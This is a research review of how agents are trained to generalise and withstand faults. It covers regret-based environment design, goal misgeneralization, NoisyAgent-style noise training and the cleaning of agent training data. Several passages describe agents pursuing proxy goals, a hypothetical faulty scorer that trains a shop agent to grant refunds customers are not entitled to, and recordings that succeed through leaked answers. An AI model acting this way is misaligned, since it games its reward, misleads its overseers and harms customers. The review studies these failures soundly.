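Choosing training levels by regret can fail, even when regret is calculated exactly, if the agent can't see everything that matters. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on opposite sides. The correct turn earns 1 point and the wrong turn loses 1. An agent can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1 that no training can reduce. If the other mazes are worth at most 0.9 points, their regret is always lower, so the selector keeps choosing the T-mazes and the agent may never learn to solve the others. Beukman and colleagues avoid this by holding the agent's behaviour fixed in the levels with the highest regret, then repeating the process on the rest.

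Selection can also give the agent a false idea of how common a hidden condition is. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that must eat either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and worth 3 points, and the banana is correct 30% of the time and worth 10. The banana is the better choice because it averages 3.0 points, while the apple averages 2.1. But if selection raises the share of apple levels to 80%, the apple averages 2.4 points and the banana 2.0, so the agent learns the wrong choice. The shop has the same problem when it can't tell whether a parcel reported as lost really is lost. If the training data contain too many false reports, the agent may become too suspicious of honest customers.

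They also tested this on a driving game with patches of black ice that the agent can't see and can't brake or accelerate on. The table gives average scores on test tracks that are longer and more complex than those in training. In the realistic mix, about 6% of the track is icy on average.

| Ice on the track | Random sampling | Regret-based replay | Replay with ice kept realistic | Corrected replay |
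|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Ordinary regret-based replay had the lowest average in every row, although some of its gaps to random sampling are small enough to be due to chance. The agent saw less ice than with random sampling, so the low averages don't come from excess caution caused by too much ice. Tracks without ice offer higher scores, so the agent could lose more on them, which is probably why the selector chose them more often.

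The corrected version can still choose icy tracks, but at each step it calculates the reward and the next situation as if ice were as likely as in the realistic mix, given what the agent has experienced so far. This gave much better results on very icy tracks without a loss on ordinary ones. To use this method, a developer needs to know how common the hidden condition really is and have a simulator that can be reset to any moment.

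### Can developers generate the right levels?

One of the two assumptions Abdel Sadek and colleagues make is that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they, or a selection program, have identified them. The experiments partly test this. When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, random sampling failed, and so did replay and the standard form of ACCEL, because neither had any such levels to store. When the researchers allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels, and the agents learned the true goal even from a mix that contained none.

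Nobody had to tell the program that the corner was a proxy, but it did need a simulator in which the cheese could move. The shop's developer would likewise need a simulator in which what a customer is entitled to can vary independently of what they request.

It is also not obvious which features to vary, and a developer who misjudges what an agent has learned to pursue might vary the wrong ones. Langosco and colleagues built CoinRun levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 attempts that reached the wall, the agent went through it and kept going right, even though the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, which suggested that it had learned to seek the wall. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, apparently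 because it had learned the colour and not the shape.

The rare levels may not have to cover every possible position. In a CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variation. They improved as Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could lie, but kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the region's size only in the distinguishing levels. Random sampling did badly at every size, while regret-based selection sometimes worked.

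### A partner in the kitchen

Suitable levels are harder to generate when the environment includes a person. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote tests for situations that a good partner should handle, such as a finished soup left on the counter, a partner who blocks the way, or one who has stopped playing. They chose situations where the right response was clear, and ran each test 50 times with varied starting positions.

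None of the trained agents scored above 65%. The tests were not impossibly hard, since a hand-written planning program scored between 75% and 95% on the three kinds of test while the researchers were developing them. The trained agents had learned by playing with simulated partners, and Knott and colleagues compared three ways of making them more robust:

- **More varied starts.** Training games began from situations that had come up in games between people. This raised scores in nearly every kind of test, but average reward with a separate set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell.
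- **More varied partners.** The agent played with 20 simulated partners instead of one. When the partners were models that imitated human players, both test scores and reward improved. When they were programs that planned their moves, the larger group made no difference or did harm.
- **More realistic partners.** A planning program was meant to behave more sensibly than an imitation model in unfamiliar situations. Using one as the partner helped with unusual kitchen situations, but not when the training also used varied starts.

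Knott and colleagues suspect that the planning partners were too different from one another for the agent to learn from. That may not be the whole explanation, because scores rose slowly as the number of planning partners increased to as many as 500. In their published summary, they name a mixture of ten imitation models and ten planning programs as the most robust choice, but in the full results it scored about the same on tests as 20 imitation models.

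Of the three, the varied starts are the closest to curated edge cases. The researchers wrote the tests separately from the training data, so the gain is fairly good evidence of robustness. A developer who looked only at average reward would have concluded that the varied starts were useless or harmful.

### Is the reward right in rare cases?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other stated assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. They acknowledge that in practice the reward may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, but they did not test what happens when it is.

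Regret-based selection could make the problem worse. Suppose the shop uses a language model to score its agent, and the scorer wrongly gives full marks for giving refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. An agent that correctly refuses gets 0 out of 1, so it appears to have a regret of 1. The program stores these cases and trains on them repeatedly until the agent gives the refunds. With random sampling, the same error would affect only the small share of training in which such customers appear. A developer who selects cases by regret therefore has more reason to check the scores of the selected cases by hand.

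Agents may not need reward information in the rare levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward information on those levels. But the researchers tested the agent in the same kind of environment it had practised in, so the result doesn't show that it would cope with a change it had never encountered.

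## Training language-model agents with faulty tools and unclear users

A program can move the cheese in a maze, but a language-model agent needs users who talk and tools that return plausible text. Researchers therefore use other language models to play difficult users and corrupt tool results. NoisyAgent, a training method that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, does this during reinforcement learning. It mixes attempts that include these disturbances with ordinary ones, and adds more disturbances as the agent learns to handle them.

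### How NoisyAgent adds noise

A language model adds noise at two points. Before a task starts, it makes the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded. During the task, it makes some tool calls fail and truncates, falsifies or pads the results of others. The user's underlying goal stays the same, so the original grading rules still apply.

Training then repeats five steps:

1. The agent attempts each task many times in parallel. Some attempts are noisy and the rest are clean.
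2. An evaluator model scores every attempt.
3. The program works out each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward *r* lies above or below the average for its group: advantage = (*r* − μ) / σ, where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Clean attempts form one group and noisy attempts another.
4. Training makes the behaviour in attempts with positive advantages more likely, and the behaviour in attempts with negative advantages less likely.
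5. The program calculates the robustness gap, Δ, between the clean and noisy attempts. If Δ is below 0.05, it makes the noise more severe and raises the share of noisy attempts, up to a maximum of half.

In one round with invented numbers, the shop's agent attempts a refund task 64 times, 48 of them clean and 16 noisy. It succeeds in 36 clean attempts (75%) and 4 noisy ones (25%). Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433 in both groups. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from a single group of 64.

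| Group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attempts | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Noisy attempts | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| All 64 together | +0.77 | −1.29 |

When noisy and clean attempts are in separate groups, a noisy success gets three times as much weight as a clean one because it is rarer, and a noisy failure gets little weight because most noisy attempts fail. In a single group, training would strongly discourage the behaviour in all 12 noisy failures, including sensible behaviour that failed because a tool was broken.

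The gap between the clean and noisy success rates in this round is 50 percentage points, so the program leaves the noise as it is. Some rounds later, the agent succeeds in 38 of 48 clean attempts (79.2%) and 12 of 16 noisy ones (75%). The gap is now 4.2 points, so the program might raise the number of noisy attempts from 16 to 24 and make the tools fail more often. The gap will probably widen again, and the noise then stays at the new level until the gap narrows.

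One task is too little to base this decision on, because one more noisy failure would have raised the gap to 10.4 points. If the gap were averaged over 32 such tasks, it would typically be off by only about two points.

The rule can also count an agent as adapted when it fails at almost everything, because its scores with and without noise are then close. On travel-booking tasks, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.75% without noise and 0.75% with it, and this one-point gap would count as successful adaptation. A threshold based on the share of successes lost would avoid this problem.

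### Results against ordinary reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and compared NoisyAgent with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms that used only clean attempts. They tested the agents in six domains, on the noisy tasks of AgentNoiseBench and on the original clean versions. NoisyAgent had the highest average score in every domain, for both models, with and without noise. The table gives mean scores across the six domains. "Ordinary" is GSPO, the algorithm that NoisyAgent builds on.

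| Model | Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 28.6 | 22.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 35.9 | 27.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 | 15% |

Ordinary training improved the agents on both clean and noisy tasks but hardly changed the share of their score lost to noise. NoisyAgent reduced that share by about two fifths, so general improvement doesn't fully explain its gain on noisy tasks. The gains on clean tasks are much smaller, at one or two points.

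In noisy retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model also made fewer tool calls after NoisyAgent training than after ordinary training (11.4 per task versus 13.7), and its replies were roughly twice as long. Chen and colleagues suggest that more explicit replies reduce the need for further calls.

They also describe a customer who wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The NoisyAgent model processed both returns. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the NoisyAgent model solved, the untrained model similarly gathered the right information and then failed to act. The comparison is with an untrained model, so it doesn't rule out that ordinary reinforcement learning would have corrected the same failure.

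A much larger model showed a similar benefit. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese delivery company where several of NoisyAgent's authors work. Its developers added noise in the same gradual way, across more than 20 domains, and reported these scores:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
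|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

On VitaBench, training without noise made the model more brittle. The share of its score lost to noise rose from 37% to 53%, and training with noise brought this down to 30%. In Meituan's tests on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 29% and GPT-5.2 lost 22%. Noise training therefore made LongCat roughly as robust to noise as strong models of the time, whose developers may or may not have used similar training.

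### How much noise is too much

Chen and colleagues removed parts of NoisyAgent one at a time, using the 8-billion-parameter model and food-delivery tasks.

| Version | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed noise level, no schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Untrained | 11.75 | 13.75 |

An agent trained with noise in every attempt did worse than one trained with no noise, even on the noisy test. It finished only 1.5 points above the untrained model on the noisy test and 1 point above it on the clean one.

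The scores appear to come from 100 tasks with four attempts each. On the noisy test, the difference between training with noise everywhere and training with no noise is 2.75 points, or 11 attempts out of 400, which could be chance. The 6.5-point difference on the clean test is less likely to be chance. The schedule's 1.5-point benefit could easily be chance, so the experiment gives better support for keeping some attempts clean than for raising the noise gradually.

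The harm probably arose because this kind of reinforcement learning needs some attempts to succeed. If every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from, and NoisyAgent discards such tasks. The untrained model succeeded in only 13.75% of clean attempts, so heavy noise could have left few usable tasks. Adding noise to every attempt also leaves no clean success rate from which to calculate the gap, so this version may have lost its schedule as well as its clean attempts.

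The ablation doesn't test whether clean and noisy attempts need separate groups. In *Bench2Robust*, a different team (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used eight clean and eight noisy attempts per task but calculated advantages over all 16 together. Their agent scored 64.3% on clean tasks before training and 64.5% after, so pooling did no visible harm to performance on clean tasks.

The amount of disturbance also matters when researchers disturb the agent itself. Companies often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run, by pruning (removing parts of the network) or quantisation (storing its parameters less precisely). In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that pruning a fifth of one type of internal channel cut the success rate of an agent trained by reinforcement learning from 57.0% to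 2.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Their method, SPrPO, multiplies the signal in each channel by 1 + ξ during training, where ξ is random noise with an average of zero. The size of the noise is

σ = ρ · *m* · *S*^(−α/2).

ρ sets the overall noise level, *m* estimates how much the current training step improves the agent, and *S* measures how sensitive the training objective is to that channel. With α = 1, a channel with four times the sensitivity score gets half as much noise.

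Sensitive channels are protected because a training step that helps on average can still do harm under many particular disturbances. Let *v* be the variance of the improvement across disturbances. A step is guaranteed to help with probability at least 1 − β if its average improvement is at least √((1 − β)*v*/β). For a probability of 90%, β is 0.1, and the average improvement must be at least three times the standard deviation. Noise in sensitive channels increases the variance and makes this condition harder to meet.

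The table gives success rates on WebShop, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Undisturbed | Internal noise | A fifth of channels pruned | 6-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 57.0 | 18.7 | 2.3 | 45.2 |
| Equal noise in every channel | 50.6 | 17.9 | 0.3 | 39.8 |
| SPrPO | 60.0 | 30.1 | 12.4 | 55.7 |

Equal noise in every channel again did worse than no noise, though runs varied by about four points on the undisturbed test. SPrPO improved all four scores, including those for pruning and quantisation, which were not part of its training. This is some evidence that robustness can carry over to new kinds of disturbance. However, the tools and users in these tests behaved normally, so the shop can't tell from this result whether its agent would handle a database timeout any better.

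### Demonstrations of recovery

Reinforcement learning leaves the agent to discover a good response to a fault. A developer can also demonstrate one. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built more than 50,000 examples of recovery from tool failures. They took recorded tool-use tasks, injected errors, cut each recording at the first failure, and had GPT-5 write a continuation that retried the call, changed its format, switched tools or stopped properly. Training then imitated the whole recording but gave extra weight to the recovery steps:

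loss = loss on the whole recording + λ × loss on the recovery steps.

This is recovery data, but unlike DAgger's data, it starts from faults the researchers chose rather than mistakes the learner made.

When the finished agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar case in a list of more than 55 failures and follows the recommended recovery. The table shows the percentage of failures from which each of four models recovered, with the effect of training separated from that of the lookup.

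| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes only | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Recovery examples helped three of the models far more than examples of success did. For Llama, the two kinds of training worked about equally well, and PALADIN did better only when Vuddanti and colleagues added the lookup. The lookup raised recovery by 15 to 31 points, so a developer could get much of the benefit without any training, as Zhu and colleagues did with a warning in the prompt.

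GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results. The agents may therefore have scored well partly because they had learned the kind of recovery that GPT-5 rates highly. Vuddanti and colleagues also describe a test with errors that were not on the lookup list, which would be valuable evidence about unfamiliar faults. However, almost all of its figures match those from their main test to the first decimal place, so it is doubtful that they are separate results.

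### Faults left out of training

The main objection to NoisyAgent is that its developers trained the agent on the kinds of fault tested by AgentNoiseBench, which most of them also worked on. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues list which of nine tool failures each robustness project covers, and their entries for NoisyAgent and AgentNoiseBench are identical. Both cover timeouts, server errors, and malformed, partial and wrong results, but not rate limits, login errors, changed data formats or outdated values.

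The training and test tasks may overlap too. NoisyAgent's main text describes automatically built training environments, but according to its appendix, the training tasks came from the same six domains as the tests. Meituan likewise built LongCat's noisy tests with its own noise program. These results therefore show robustness to anticipated faults, probably in familiar kinds of work. That is still useful, because a shop can predict that its database will sometimes time out, but the results don't show how agents handle faults that nobody anticipated.

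In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by leaving one category of faults, runtime errors, out of training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples with 16 kinds of disturbance, such as misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it on six runtime errors: timeouts, rate limits, login errors, server errors, malformed results and changed parameters. In each test, the first tool call returned an error, and the agent had one more turn to make the right call.

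| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Disturbed examples only | 64.3 | 41.2 |
| Half ordinary, half disturbed | 65.8 | 42.6 |

Training on disturbed examples left a robustness gap of 23.1 points, about 27% smaller than the 31.5-point gap after ordinary training. The untrained model's gap was 23.7 points, so most of the improvement reversed the increase caused by ordinary training. The model trained on disturbed examples was still about four points more accurate after an error than the untrained model, but with only 199 underlying tasks, a difference of that size could be chance.

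Training only on disturbed examples did no harm here, whereas adding noise to every attempt did with NoisyAgent. The disturbances here were probably easier to learn from, because each example required a single tool call with a known answer, while a NoisyAgent task could go wrong at many steps. The right share of noise seems to depend on how often the agent can still succeed.

The agent improved mainly because it gave up less often. After ordinary training, it failed 808 times, and in 380 of those it gave up without making another call. After disturbed training, it failed 702 times and gave up in about 240. Retrying always made sense in this test because only the first call could fail, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. If the shop's payment tool sends a refund and then times out before confirming it, an agent that tries again may refund the customer twice.

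Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also left misleading information about tools out of training, such as a name that suggests a tool is fast or cheap when its description contradicts this. Accuracy on these cases was 18.8% after ordinary training and 23.0% after training on other disturbances. Including such cases without enlarging the training set raised accuracy to 30.3%. Training on other disturbances gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from including these cases.

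Chen, Nguyen and colleagues raise a related criticism of random faults like NoisyAgent's. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the error happens to disappear on the next call, while a sensible response may still earn a low reward if the error persists. They therefore assigned each training task to one of three situations: retrying could work, the agent had to switch to another tool, or nothing could work and the agent should hand over to a person.

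Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on retail tasks in which up to 40% of tool calls went wrong. On new retail tasks with the same nine kinds of fault, success rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. Without further training, the gains elsewhere were smaller: 2.7 points on airline tasks, 1.5 points on a general tool-use benchmark, and too little on telecoms tasks to distinguish from chance. Transfer to new domains was therefore limited even though the model had already trained on these kinds of fault.

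Written guidance worked better than this training. The team gave the untrained model a page of instructions with estimated chances of recovery, alternative tools and rules for retrying, and its success rate on new retail tasks rose to 36.9%. Combining the guidance with training raised it to 40.8%. The combination's advantage shrank as faults became rarer, from 22.2 points when 40% of calls could go wrong to 9.0 points when 5% could. These results don't show whether the agent learned when to stop, because the reward gave no credit for correctly handing over an impossible task.

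All six runtime errors that Zhou, Yuan and colleagues held out came with an error message, which gives the agent a reason to try again. Silent faults give the agent no such reason. Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

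Practice with one kind of error may not help much with another, even within a single task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors and found that agents that had recovered from one error did better with a later error of the same type, but it found only limited evidence of a benefit across types. This finding concerns what agents pick up during a task, not in training, but it is consistent with the small gains on held-out faults.

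Training on silent faults seems to help. When Chen, Nguyen and colleagues included wrong values among their training faults, reinforcement learning raised success on such cases from 29.2% to 39.8%, with the written guidance present in both conditions. None of these teams trained an agent only on visible errors and then tested it on silent ones, so a shop that has trained its agent on timeouts has little evidence about whether the agent will notice an outdated refund policy.

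## When training data is too clean

Many developers remove the same kinds of faults from their training data that Chen and colleagues added for NoisyAgent. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, describes an agent that learned web research from recordings of stronger models. Its developers discarded recordings with failed calls to outside software, invalid tool results, irregular formatting, wrong answers or poor overall quality, and trained the agent on the remaining 33,000. These checks catch real errors, but they also remove most examples of tools failing.

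### What cleaning takes away

Successful demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that an agent that learns only from experts never observes what happens after an action an expert wouldn't take.

Keeping only successes also changes the mix of situations. Suppose the shop's developer collects attempts by an agent that fails on 2% of common requests and 60% of rare ones, and rare requests make up 1% of the traffic. The successes among all attempts are

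- common: 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.970
- rare: 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004

Rare requests now make up only about 0.4% of the training data, and those that remain are the ones the agent could already handle.

A filter can also remove content that merely tends to occur alongside its target. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters that remove harmful text from a language model's initial training data. All the filters based on word rules or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

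Tidy data can also teach a model to rely on the format. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) examined Agent-FLAN, which trains agents on recordings of tasks done correctly, including some from a simulated household called ALFWorld. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 67.2% of the household tasks but only 1.1% of tasks in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. A general-purpose chat model of the same size completed 7.8% of the laboratory tasks. In one example, reordering the descriptions of the available actions made the trained agent fail a household task. In unfamiliar environments, it also tended to repeat a wrong action whatever response it got.

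### Training in one environment and testing in others

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how training an agent in one environment affects its performance in others. The team used ALFWorld, SciWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. They first gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a short round of reinforcement learning in WebShop, because it almost never succeeded there at the start.

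They then trained separate copies by reinforcement learning, each in a single environment, and tested them in the others. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the last four saved versions of each agent. The table gives success rates in per cent and leaves out the laboratory, where this model hardly ever succeeded.

| Trained in | Observations in training | Household | Shop | Puzzle |
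|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| Household | Original | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Household | With irrelevant text | 73.5 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Shop | Original | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Shop | With irrelevant text | 17.8 | 62.0 | 11.0 |
| Puzzle | Original | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 |
| Puzzle | With irrelevant text | 21.2 | 24.8 | 49.2 |

Training in the household nearly tripled success there but cut success in the shop from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training on the puzzle cut success in the shop by about as much, though training elsewhere reduced success on the puzzle only slightly.

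Liu and colleagues made the observations less tidy by adding irrelevant text to about half of the training attempts. In the household, they added sentences about extra objects, such as a dusty mug near the sink. In the shop, they added advertisements, washing instructions and unrelated products. They kept the goals, available actions and rewards the same. Adding too little text had no noticeable effect on performance in the other environments, and adding too much made the training tasks hard to learn.

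Adding the text to household training raised the shop score from 15.2% to 23.8% but lowered the puzzle score from 14.0% to 11.2%. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second starting model. Across both models, the added text raised the score in 11 of 15 comparisons on unfamiliar environments, lowered it in three and left one unchanged, with an average gain of about 2.8 percentage points. In 14 of the 15, the agent still did worse than before reinforcement learning, so the text mostly limited the damage. The paper overstates the relative gains for the first model. For household training, it reports 32.6%, but its own success rates imply about 20%.

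Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their general ability when training requires them to pick out what matters from a lot of information and plan many steps ahead. The household environment has the shortest observations, averaging 1,572 characters compared with 2,851 to 3,114 in the others, and training on it preserved other skills least in the second set of experiments. Realism did not seem to matter, since training on the abstract puzzle preserved laboratory skills better than training on the household environment did. The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish such a pattern.

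The added text tests the idea more directly, but it made the observations longer and also varied at random, so either the length or the variety could explain the benefit. Some of the text may also have been relevant, since the list of extra objects includes knives and one of the household tasks is to find two knives.

An agent can also rely on narrow patterns if it acts without reasoning first. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the first model did slightly better at household tasks after training on them (77.0% success) than it did with reasoning, but its success rate in the shop was only 0.8%. After training in the shop, however, the agent without reasoning did better on the puzzle than the one with it.

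### What a warm-up protects

The second starting model had an extra stage of imitation learning before reinforcement learning. The data for that stage came mostly from expert demonstrations in the laboratory, with smaller amounts from the first model's own attempts in the household and the shop, and none from the puzzle. The table shows how success rates changed when each model then trained in a different environment.

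| Tested in | In the warm-up data? | Then trained in | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Yes | Household | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| Shop | Yes | Puzzle | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Household | Yes | Shop | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| Household | Yes | Puzzle | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| Puzzle | No | Household | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| Puzzle | No | Shop | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

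The warm-up protected skills in the environments it covered but left the puzzle, which it didn't cover, more exposed. The puzzle score rose slightly right after the warm-up, and the harm appeared only after further training elsewhere. A developer who tested the agent straight after the warm-up would have missed it.

The household and shop attempts in the warm-up data were also unfiltered. The model that produced them succeeded at only about a quarter of household tasks and a third of shop tasks, so most of the attempts probably failed. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing how an environment responds can be enough to preserve a skill.

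### Mistakes followed by corrections

A more deliberate approach is to add mistakes and their corrections to the training data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on small language models trained from scratch on artificial maths problems. Before some steps of a solution, their program inserted a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, then a marker meaning "go back", then the correct step. All models trained on the same amount of text, so those given mistakes trained on fewer problems.

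When the training data had a 50% chance of a mistake before each step, accuracy on the hardest problems in one set rose from 78% to 94%, and the average across all tests rose from 91.8% to 97.5%. Training the models to reproduce the mistakes, rather than only to read them, made almost no difference.

The models did not simply learn to make mistakes, because the mistakes were spread over many possibilities. Suppose there are two correct steps and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples continue with a wrong one. Each correct step then has a probability of 0.5 / 2 = 25%, and each wrong one 0.5 / 8 = 6.25%. A model that picks the most likely continuation still chooses a correct step.

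Correcting a mistake was much harder for the models than noticing it. Models trained on data without mistakes often showed internal signs that they had made one. But when the researchers used a 99% accurate detector to make such a model retry its bad steps, accuracy on the hardest problems rose by only about two points.

Ye and colleagues also found that the skill was hard to add later. They took models trained on clean solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on solutions with a 20% chance of a mistake. Average accuracy was 91.8% before fine-tuning and between 85.2% and 92.9% after, depending on the settings. Adjusting all the parameters worked, but took as much compute as training a new model.

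Later projects nevertheless used corrections to improve existing models. *RetrySQL* (2025) applied the same format to models that write database queries. For agents, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o write text adventures in which a player makes at least two mistakes and corrects them after seeing the results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,000 of these and compared it with variants. The table shows how far, in per cent, the agents got through the tasks in each environment. BabyAI is a grid world, PDDL is a set of planning puzzles, and Jericho is a set of text adventure games.

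| Model trained to reproduce | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps and corrections | 61.5 | 51.7 | 33.1 | 37.4 | 26.2 |
| Correct steps, but not corrections | 58.8 | 45.6 | 22.7 | 37.4 | 16.1 |
| Everything, including mistakes | 43.9 | 31.6 | 19.0 | 28.3 | 18.4 |
| Recordings without any mistakes | 65.2 | 43.1 | 21.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |

Corrections helped in every environment except the household one, where clean recordings did slightly better. Training the model to reproduce both the mistakes and the corrections worked worse than training on clean recordings in four of the five environments. Fu and colleagues note that this contradicts the earlier maths result.

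The stage of training may explain part of the disagreement. In the lightest version of Ye and colleagues' fine-tuning, average accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.5% when the model was not trained to reproduce the mistakes, although this had hardly mattered when models learned from scratch. The mistakes also differed, because the maths program chose wrong steps at random, whereas GPT-4o may have written the same few plausible mistakes many times, which would make its mistakes easier to learn.

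*ReTerm* (2026) trains a model to recover from its own mistakes. The researchers ran the model on tasks that it performs by typing commands in a computer terminal, and saved the state of the machine after each failed attempt. A stronger model then continued from there. They kept roughly 10,000 of its recoveries, all of which passed the task's own check, and trained the first model to reproduce them. The method is close to Lauffer and colleagues' expert takeovers, except that the expert steps in after a failure.

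### Successes only, or failures as well

Some failed attempts may be useful even if nobody corrects them. *Terminal-World* (2026) collected 5,723 attempts at terminal tasks by a strong model, of which about 2,300 succeeded. It then trained smaller models on different selections of these attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks they solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate test.

| Training data | Attempts | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
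|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 5,700 | 15.7 | 21.3 |
| Successes and failures, fewer attempts | 2,300 | 12.4 | 18.0 |
| Successes only | 2,300 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| Successes, with failures penalised | 5,700 | 9.0 | 14.6 |

With datasets of equal size, both models did better when trained on the mixed data. But each difference was only two tasks out of 89, so it could be chance. Discarding all the failures lowered each model's score by five tasks, though part of that loss came from having less data.

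*Terminal-World* says the failures were useful because they added harder tasks and more examples of error correction, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Penalising failures probably did harm because a failed attempt can contain many correct steps, and the penalty discouraged those too.

An attempt's success is therefore a crude guide to its value as training data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared two ways of filtering attempts by agents whose task was to train other language models. Filtering by the agent's behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, while filtering by results gave 26.13. Agents trained on the attempts filtered by behaviour completed at least one successful training run in all 12 test settings, compared with 10 for those trained on the attempts filtered by results. However, filtering by results led to improvements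 in one more setting than filtering by behaviour did.

Stricter filtering can also help. In *Meta-Task* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 3,221 carefully selected terminal recordings scored 3.3 points higher than one trained on 5,004 recordings filtered only for passing their tests. The stricter filter mainly removed successes that were too easy, so the gain isn't necessarily an argument for cleaner data. In some of these successes, comments or example files gave away much of the answer, and in others the agent finished after very little work.

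Other developers now write rules that allow some mistakes. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) keeps failed attempts in which the agent diagnoses a problem and revises its approach, but drops those that repeat ineffective actions or ignore feedback. It also rejects successes that relied on leaked answers. *VeriGraph* (2026) is more cautious and keeps a small share of recordings with mistakes, but only if the agent recovers and reaches an acceptable answer.

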